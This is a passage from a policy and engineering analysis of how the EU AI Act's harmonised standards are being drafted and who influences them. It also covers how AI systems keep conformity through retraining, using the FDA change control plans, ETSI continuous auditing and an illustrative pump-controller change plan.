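The duties apply on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. Without a cited standard, the pump company could follow the draft on human oversight and explain any departures from it. The company would have no presumption of conformity, but it would at least have a method that a large group of experts had worked on.

The Commission could fill the gap by writing common specifications. One possible ground for doing so, a missed deadline, has existed since 31 August 2025. But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any. It said it might issue guidance to cover the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

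There are good reasons for this reluctance. The officials would face the same hard questions as the committee, such as how much time an operator needs, with fewer engineers to ask. If they announced a rival text, some experts might also stop working on the standard. But a text from a public authority would be free to read, and somebody politically accountable would have approved it.

The weak point in the Commission's plan is timing, because common specifications also take time to write and are useful as a fallback only if someone starts on them before they are certain to be needed. If the Commission waits until the autumn of 2027 to conclude that the oversight standard will not be ready, providers will have neither the standard nor the specifications in time. It could avoid this by setting a date, such as 1 May 2027, after which it will start writing specifications for every subject that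 has no adopted standard. Guidance would be quicker, but it creates no presumption of conformity.

The amending regulation also adds to the work by calling on the Commission to request, without undue delay, further standards for companies that must meet both the AI Act and another product law. These are meant to build on the AI Act standards that the Commission has cited, and it has cited one so far. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act fits with those product laws.

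### Why the work took so long

Smith attributes the delay partly to the committee being one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and partly to the request covering some subjects for which no state of the art exists. The second reason is probably more important, because standards committees normally write down what good engineers already do. JTC 21 could draw on an international draft and decades of practice in other software for logging, but it had little to draw on for the question of how many job applicants an AI system may wrongly reject.

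The Commission also limited the committee's use of international standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that European standardisation favours international standards where they fit. For the AI Act, the 2025 request allows this only if the international standard is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and the Union's values. The Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for quality management, so the committee had to produce a European text.

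The Commission was right to refuse the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, because a company could then have claimed the presumption of conformity after managing only the risks to its own business. Adoption would have been much faster, and would have suited companies that sell worldwide, which would rather build one management system than two. The Commission could have made its position clear in the first request, though, before the committee had spent time finding out which international texts were acceptable.

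The format of the law also caused trouble. Gornet and Maxwell point out that the AI Act is modelled on product safety rules, unlike earlier EU laws on digital technology such as the GDPR. The Commission checks harmonised standards against criteria suited to products, one of which is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This criterion works for a pressure valve, but it is an odd test for a standard on quality management, which is almost entirely about the company, or for one on human oversight, which would be of little use if it ignored the overseer's competence. The Commission did cite EN 18286, so it presumably applies the criterion with some flexibility.

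The European Commission (2025) conceded that fundamental rights might appear to be "a new challenge" in a product safety law. It said that its request made strong references to inclusive working and to expertise in fundamental rights, and that more experts in that field were taking part than for other product safety laws. This fairly answers the charge that nobody involved had the right knowledge. The mix of expertise also helps to explain the slow pace, since specialists in discrimination law and software testers need time to agree on wording that both can use.

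CEN and CENELEC do not pay most of the people who write the standards. Their employers lend them, or they give their own time, so progress depends on how many hours they can spare. The Commission has given CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI standards, and such grants can pay for secretariat support or subcontracted experts. Money can help with editing and scheduling, but it helps less with persuading other people.

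Close supervision by the Commission may also have slowed the drafting, though it should save time later. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The Commission often hires outside consultants to check standards for other laws, but it has kept this work in house for the AI standards. It says that standards checked by consultants commonly reached the end of the process and then failed. Dealing with each observer's comment takes the committee some time, but a rejection after publication would cause a much longer delay. EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption, which is some evidence that the early checks worked.

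### What the shortened procedure gives up

When a draft skips the formal vote under the October 2025 decision, the committee also waits to address comments from the enquiry until the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication. Postponing this work saves more time than skipping the vote.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a water engineer notices during the enquiry that a draft lets providers measure reaction time from the alarm instead of from the first sign of trouble. In the water network, equipment needs 30 seconds to confirm a fall in pressure before it sounds the alarm, so an operator with a real margin of 30 seconds would appear to have 60. Under the normal procedure, the committee would correct the draft before anyone could rely on it, but under the shortened one the flaw could go into the published standard. If the Commission then cited that standard, a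 provider could use the wrong measurement and still claim the presumption of conformity until the next edition.

The European decision is therefore riskier than the ISO and IEC shortcut, which is open only to drafts that need no technical changes. Previously, a national body that broadly liked a draft but had found one serious mistake could vote in favour, attach a comment, and check the correction before the final vote. Now it must either oppose the whole draft or accept that the mistake may be published. Some bodies will vote against drafts they would once have supported, which could bring back part of the delay.

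The drawback of the small drafting group is that other members have less influence. CEN and CENELEC say that each of its drafts goes to the relevant working group for information and final comments. By then the structure and compromises are settled, so a member who was not in the drafting group can ask for changes to sentences but hardly for a different approach. This affects small organisations most, since they can seldom afford to send someone to both the drafting group and the working group.

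CEN and CENELEC defend the package as exceptional and temporary. They point out that they consulted the officially recognised groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment on the decision, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. They also had a strong practical argument that a slightly flawed standard on logging, for example, is probably better than none. Without standards, every provider would have to invent its own method, and the companies with the largest legal departments would cope best.

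That argument is weaker for the risk standard, prEN 18228, where comments are more likely to concern substance, such as who decides how much harm is acceptable. If the committee receives serious technical comments, the fixed dates now leave it time to spend three more months on them. At the pace of EN 18286, the standard could still be cited before December 2027.

The Commission's own assessment and a formal objection procedure remain as safeguards. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it falls short of the law, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Neither safeguard can change a standard's wording, so a flawed text has to go back to the committee, and providers have no standard in the meantime.

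### Who sits in JTC 21

Nobody has published official figures on whom the members of JTC 21 work for. In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results show that more than half of the experts are independent or come from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says a few large companies dominate the work.

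Both could be right. "Independent" is a broad label and may include consultants whose clients are technology companies. A headcount also counts an expert who drafts clauses every week the same as one who attends twice a year. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. When participants pass on information from outside the official minutes, a code of conduct also forbids them to reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for.

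Some information about who influences the standards is public. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the drafts on risk, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the work on inclusiveness, while the environmental group ECOS mostly observes. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status that can comment on drafts, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

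The EU pays for some of this, giving the four recognised groups an average of about €4.2 million a year between them: €1.65 million for small firms, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for workers. But this money has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery. The Commission admits that the length of the process and the cost of attending still make it hard for them to take part.

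The Commission adds that industry has to play a central role, because its engineers know the systems and its companies will use the standards. That is true, and people who had never run a pump controller would write a poor standard for one, but it isn't a reason to keep the engineers' employers secret.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents on affiliations. CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's papers on their own platform, which a limited number of Commission officials can log in to.

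The group had already complained to the Ombudsman in July. It asked for publication of the experts' affiliations, a requirement that consultants declare their interests and clients, public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests. It suggested using as a model the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on new laws.

The Commission rejected that model, arguing mainly that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. It also said that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, and that publishing their papers might harm their business.

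The first argument is a good one against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them. JTC 21 could publish a list of names and employers without excluding any engineers. Open minutes are harder to justify, because experts may speak less freely about their employers' failures if a competitor or journalist can read their comments the next day. Minutes that record decisions and reasons without naming speakers would be a reasonable compromise.

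CEN and CENELEC replied separately that, under their rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. They also pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and said these efforts went beyond what was usual for other standards.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards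 for AI* (2026) made this appeal public. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, but the Commission could attach conditions to the requests for standards it writes and the grants it pays.

### Who may read the texts

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether two non-profit organisations could have access to harmonised standards (case C-588/21 P, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*). It held that these standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission's 2025 request acknowledges that people may use the EU's document-access rules to ask for the AI standards.

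The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgment does not cover drafts, experts' contributions or minutes. On this narrow reading, a resident of the city with the pump controller could ask the Commission for EN 18286 from October 2026, but not for the draft on human oversight. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, so that question remains open until someone brings a case.

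The Commission's reading is legally plausible, since a draft has no legal effect. But it gives people a right to read the text only once they can no longer change it. Before that, they may have to pay. DIN sold the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, and DIN (2026) lists the draft on human oversight from €105.20. Some national bodies let registered readers see drafts for free while comments are open. Anyone who misses the comment period, or wants to compare drafts over time, would spend at least €255 on these two documents.

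Standards bodies get part of their income from such sales, so free access would require another source of money. Charging for access does little harm for ordinary product standards, because most readers are companies that will use the text, but many of the people affected by standards on fundamental rights will never buy one. Making drafts free in every member state during the enquiry would be a modest change and would probably bring in better comments.

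### Private bodies and questions of rights

A more basic objection underlies the dispute over minutes. A committee of experts has no obvious mandate to decide for 450 million people how high-risk AI systems should protect fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes the task of CEN and CENELEC as including "broader discretionary choices" about that protection. If an AI system screens job applicants, for instance, somebody has to decide how large a difference between its error rates for men and women is tolerable.

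The Commission replies that it makes the final decision, not the committee. It says it sets the task, observes the drafting, and refuses a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements. It also accepts that a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction*, makes it responsible for monitoring the process in detail.

These controls work well when a standard contradicts the law, but badly where the law leaves the answer open. The Act requires appropriate accuracy without giving a figure, so an official comparing the standard with the Act would find no conflict whether a committee set the tolerable gap at 2% or 5%. Parliament's right to object has the same limit, because Parliament can object only that the standard does not meet the Act's requirements.

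Leaving the figure out of the standard doesn't solve this, since the provider then chooses it. The Commission could instead set such figures in common specifications, with a public consultation and a vote by the member states, and leave the measurement methods to JTC 21. With fewer political disputes to settle by consensus, the committee might also have lost less time.

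## Keeping a system in conformity when it changes

A certificate covers one version of a system under one edition of a standard, and either can change. If the provider retrains the pump controller, the old test results may no longer describe it, and someone has to decide which tests to repeat. When a committee publishes a new edition, the unchanged controller may not meet it, so there also has to be a decision about how long the old edition remains acceptable.

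### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. This applies even if the same deployer keeps using the system.

Letting the pump controller set the chlorine dose as well would clearly alter its purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of one that may affect compliance. Unplanned retraining is harder to classify. A version trained on data from a hot summer may do better in July and worse in January, and the definition does not specify how much worse is too much. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the subject. A cautious provider would assume that any unplanned change to the model affects compliance until tests show otherwise.

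Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. This rule may not cover the pump controller, which does not learn while it runs, since its maker retrains it and installs each version separately. But the definition of substantial modification leads to much the same result, because planned retraining is not "unforeseen". The documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical means of keeping the system compliant, so a sentence reserving the right to improve the model from time to time would hardly be enough.

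A deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider. If a utility engineer retrained the controller on the city's data without the maker's involvement, the utility could take on all the provider's duties.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Companies save time and money when a change counts as minor, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous that incentive can be. US authorities first certified the 737 in 1967. For the MAX, which had larger engines, Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. Under the US rule for changed products, reviewers concentrate on the new parts and whatever they affect, and much of the rest keeps its older approval. This is reasonable in principle, because decades of service are better evidence about the unchanged parts than most test programmes can provide.

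The new engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

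The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. It recommended reviewing changed aircraft as a whole, including how changes add up and how pilots respond to them. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as familiar. According to the congressional committee that investigated the crashes, Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator.

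A full certification from scratch might also have missed the fault, because the FAA had incomplete information about MCAS. The case is therefore weak evidence against reusing old approvals in general. It is much stronger evidence that a reviewer must be told when a planned change grows, as MCAS did, and must compare the whole system with the one originally approved.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

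The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving AI changes before they happen. Manufacturers normally need a new application for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, which is impractical for a model they retrain every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without further applications.

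The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report that the FDA issued a new edition on 18 August 2025. The FDA's web page for that edition (2025) lists the same three parts.

The plan begins with a *description of modifications*, in which the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, each of which it can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make them, whether software or a person will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

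Next comes the *modification protocol*, which sets out for each change how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The developers must not have access to the test data. Even then, repeated use of one test set can mislead. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developers try 20 such models on the same data, the chance that at least one passes is

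1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

assuming that the results are independent. The FDA therefore asks how the manufacturer will prevent bias from repeated testing.

The protocol also compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed. Suppose a provider retrains the pump controller four times a year, compares each version only with the last, and allows up to 5% more low-pressure minutes each time. After two years, low-pressure minutes could have risen by 48% (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48) even though every update passed.

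If a version misses its pass marks, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. This exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, so an auditor should ask to see failed runs as well as successful ones. The protocol also covers how users learn of an update and how the manufacturer monitors it afterwards. The FDA suggests asking, among other questions, whether there will be criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

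The last part, the *impact assessment*, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. Nobody took this step with New Zealand's leaking houses. For the pump controller, using fewer sensors and using a longer demand forecast might each be safe alone, but a controller with both changes would be less likely to detect that its forecast was wrong.

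One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if the software still detects real emergencies about as well as before. A retrained version that does both can go straight into use. Another version turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

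A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

### How many manufacturers use these plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, so the plans probably cover only a small share of the devices in use. These figures count approved plans, not the updates manufacturers have made under them.

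At least one manufacturer has used its plan for a substantial update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The protocol also required a check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

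The FDA reads a plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, the maker of the pump controller assesses its own product, so it could write a permissive plan and approve it itself. An authority might object later, but probably only after something had gone wrong. The utility can guard against this by attaching the plan to its contract and paying an independent engineer to review it.

### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

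A change plan governs updates, but a system can also fall out of conformity without an update, because the world around it changes. ETSI's technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes a way to check for this automatically. Following it gives no presumption of conformity, and the AI Act does not require it, but a provider could use the results in the monitoring that the Act requires after sale. The EU's amending regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance on that monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

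The provider first gathers all the requirements that apply to the system and identifies the risks behind them. It then gives each requirement a metric, a threshold, a measurement method and a measurement frequency, and has to justify the threshold by the system's intended use. The provider records this in a file that people can review and the assessment software can read.

Each assessment starts either at a planned point, such as a weekly check or the release of a new model, or in response to an event, such as a fall in performance or a security anomaly. The software collects evidence from logs, model parameters and data samples, calculates the metrics, and compares them with the thresholds. If the metrics are within the thresholds, the system receives or keeps its conformity status. Otherwise, the status is adjusted or revoked, and the next cycle tests whether the repair has worked.

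ETSI illustrates this with a model that forecasts a retailer's sales. The metric is the population stability index, which measures how far current data have moved from the training data. Let *p* be the share of the training data in a given category and *q* the share now. The index is the sum over all categories of

(*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*).

Suppose water demand was low in 50% of the hours in the pump controller's training data, medium in 40% and high in 10%. In a hot summer the shares become 40%, 30% and 30% (illustrative figures). The index is then

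0.022 + 0.029 + 0.220 ≈ 0.27.

The retailer's index also reaches 0.27, above its threshold of 0.20. The report changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and requires retraining within eight days, but it includes no instructions for the meantime. A retailer can probably tolerate poor forecasts for a week, but the water utility needs an interim rule. For example, the pumps could run under their local regulators until the index falls or a retrained version passes its tests.

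The specification describes three routes for using the results:

- *Self-assessment*: the provider reviews the report and records the status itself.
- *Third-party assessment*: an outside body gets access to the report and the evidence, if necessary through an automatic data link, and reaches its own verdict.
- *Certification*: a certification body audits the results of either route and issues or withdraws a certificate. With a constant supply of data this could become a "living certificate" that software renews or revokes.

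On every route, the provider chooses the metrics and runs the measurements, although an outside auditor may check those choices. The auditor should therefore take a few measurements of its own, for instance from the pumps' electricity meters.

### What the metrics leave out

One objection to continuous auditing is that it directs attention to whatever is easy to measure. ETSI accepts a source of requirements only if someone can derive metrics from it and audit it continuously, and every resulting requirement must allow quantitative evaluation. A drift index easily meets these conditions, but whether the night operator feels free to override the controller does not, so the report could omit this while the dashboard shows no problems. The assessment also leaves out risks that the provider has accepted, even though they may grow.

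A metric can also measure the wrong thing. In another of ETSI's examples, a customer support assistant must not reveal personal data in more than 0.5% of its outputs and log entries. A scan finds such data in 0.3%, so the system passes. But if the scanner detects only half the leaks, the true rate is 0.6% and it should have failed. ETSI requires providers to identify the uncertainty in their measurements, which here would mean planting known leaks to see how many the scanner finds.

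Automatic checks are clearly better than annual audits at catching fast changes in measurable quantities. An audit in March would not have noticed that demand had changed in July. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* points out that security and risk teams often work from documents that describe a system as it was months ago. If automatic checks track fast changes, auditors have more time to interview operators, but a company might drop the interviews to save money. A standard could prevent this by requiring the audit report to list every requirement that has no metric and the date a person last examined it.

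### When a new edition comes out

After a new edition of a standard appears, certificates for the old edition eventually stop being accepted, even though the new edition does not make them false. In the transition to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, certificates for the 2013 edition lapsed by 31 October 2025, even if they had been issued for longer. A company that earned a three-year certificate in April 2024 could use it for only about 18 months unless it passed a further audit.

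When a harmonised standard is revised, the Commission can cite the new edition in the Official Journal and set a date on which the old citation ends. After that date, a provider can no longer use the old edition to claim a presumption of conformity for systems it places on the market. The controller already running in the water network does not become illegal, but if the company sells a copy to another city the next day, that copy has to meet the new edition or the company has to show by other means that it meets the law. Revising one standard can also lead to revisions of others, since CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging relies on the standards for risk management and quality management.

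Where the AI Act requires an outside body to certify a system, the certificate lasts at most four years for uses on the Act's own list and five for products covered by other safety laws, and the system is then due for reassessment. The pump company assesses itself and has no such expiry date, so the utility could put one in the contract.

Good records make a new edition of a standard much easier to adopt. Suppose the new edition shortens the time limit for the stop control from 10 seconds to 8. If the technicians recorded the time of each of the 30 trials, and the slowest took 7.4 seconds, the company can show immediately that the control meets the new limit. If they wrote only "pass", somebody has to go back to the pumping stations and repeat the trials.

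Legislators can also prevent a new edition of a standard from having legal effect by writing the old one into law. The FDA's rule on quality systems, which took effect on 2 February 2026, incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. Manufacturers had two years' notice and know which text applies, but that text was already ten years old when the rule took effect. A newer edition will not change their legal duties until the FDA amends the rule.

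### Systems sold before the rules apply

The AI Act gives a grace period to models first sold before its high-risk duties apply, but systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This deadline probably applies to the pump controller if the city's water department runs the network. If a private water company runs it, the exemption could last until the controller's design changes significantly.

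The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation first describe the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged", then say that a "significant change" ends it. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. This causes a problem for makers who regularly retrain older systems. A change is not substantial if the maker foresaw it in the initial conformity assessment, but a system sold before the duties applied may never have had one. The maker could write a change plan before 2 December 2027 and follow it, although an authority might not accept the plan in place of an assessment.

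Exempting older systems spares companies from removing equipment that works, and the maker could not have designed it to rules that did not yet apply. But an exemption without an end date discourages improvement. If the maker discovers in 2029 that the controller ignores frozen sensors, the repair might count as a significant change and bring in every duty at once, so leaving the fault alone would be cheapest. A fixed end date for all older systems, combined with an exception for safety repairs, would remove most of that incentive. The Act already sets an end date for one group of private companies. Providers whose generative AI systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

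### A change plan for the pump controller

The pump company could combine the FDA's three parts with ETSI's automatic triggers. In this example, the initial assessment includes the plan, the utility's engineer has reviewed it, and all figures are illustrative. It sorts changes as follows:

| Change | New assessment? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the same model design on new data from this network, up to four times a year | No | Pass the release tests below |
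| Replacing a sensor with one of the same type | No | Calibrate it and compare it with its neighbours for a week |
| Adding a temperature forecast as an input | No, because the plan names this input | Pass the release tests, including cases where the forecast is missing or wrong |
| Connecting a new district | Yes | Repeat the risk analysis and the tests for the enlarged network |
| Changing the monitor, the relays or the pressure limits | Yes | Repeat the stop trials and the monitor trials |
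| Replacing the underlying model | Yes | Repeat every test that depends on the model's behaviour |
| Controlling the chlorine dose | Yes | Assess the new purpose from the beginning |

A retrained version has to pass three release tests. It must get through 3,000 simulated emergencies, including heatwaves and frozen sensors, without setting a dangerous pressure, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 such cases. On a year of data kept back from training, it may cause at most 5% more low-pressure minutes than the version in the initial assessment. It then receives live readings for two weeks without controlling the pumps. It produces 241,920 commands in that time, and an engineer reviews every one that differs from the current version's by more than 0.5 bar.

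The two-week trial doesn't test how the new version deals with the results of its own commands, so the company lets it control five pumping stations for a week before it takes over all 60. Including the simulations, an update takes about a month.

The rule for going back to the old version might read:

> The operator on duty shall restore the previous version if, within 30 days of an update, the pressure monitor intervenes or the pressure exceeds 5.5 bar on 17 or more occasions. If the previous version is unsuitable for current conditions, the operator shall switch the pumps to their local regulators.

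The rule needs both triggers. The monitor normally intervenes once in two years, so an intervention within 30 days would happen by chance after only about 4% of updates. But even if a bad version made interventions ten times as frequent, the chance of seeing one in that time would be only 34%. Pressures above 5.5 bar are more common, so they reveal a problem sooner. If ten in 30 days is normal, 17 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but about 78% of the time if the new version had doubled the rate.

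The company may have retrained the controller because the old version no longer worked well enough, which is why the rule includes its last sentence. The company should also practise returning to the previous version before each release, since that version may be unable to read data that the new one has stored.

Replacing the underlying model, for example with a general forecasting model from another company, invalidates more of the evidence. The simulations, the live trial, the operators' test with planted faults and the estimate of one dangerous event in two years all have to be redone. The tests of the relays and the monitor remain valid if the new model cannot interfere with them. Without that separate protection, the company would again need 30 million hours of operation without a failure.

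The utility's maintenance agent is more exposed to such a replacement because it runs on another company's language model. The agent's provider can keep using the same version only until the model company withdraws it. The provider should therefore negotiate a notice period longer than its reassessment takes, and the utility should know which repairs its staff would have to plan by hand if the new model failed the tests.
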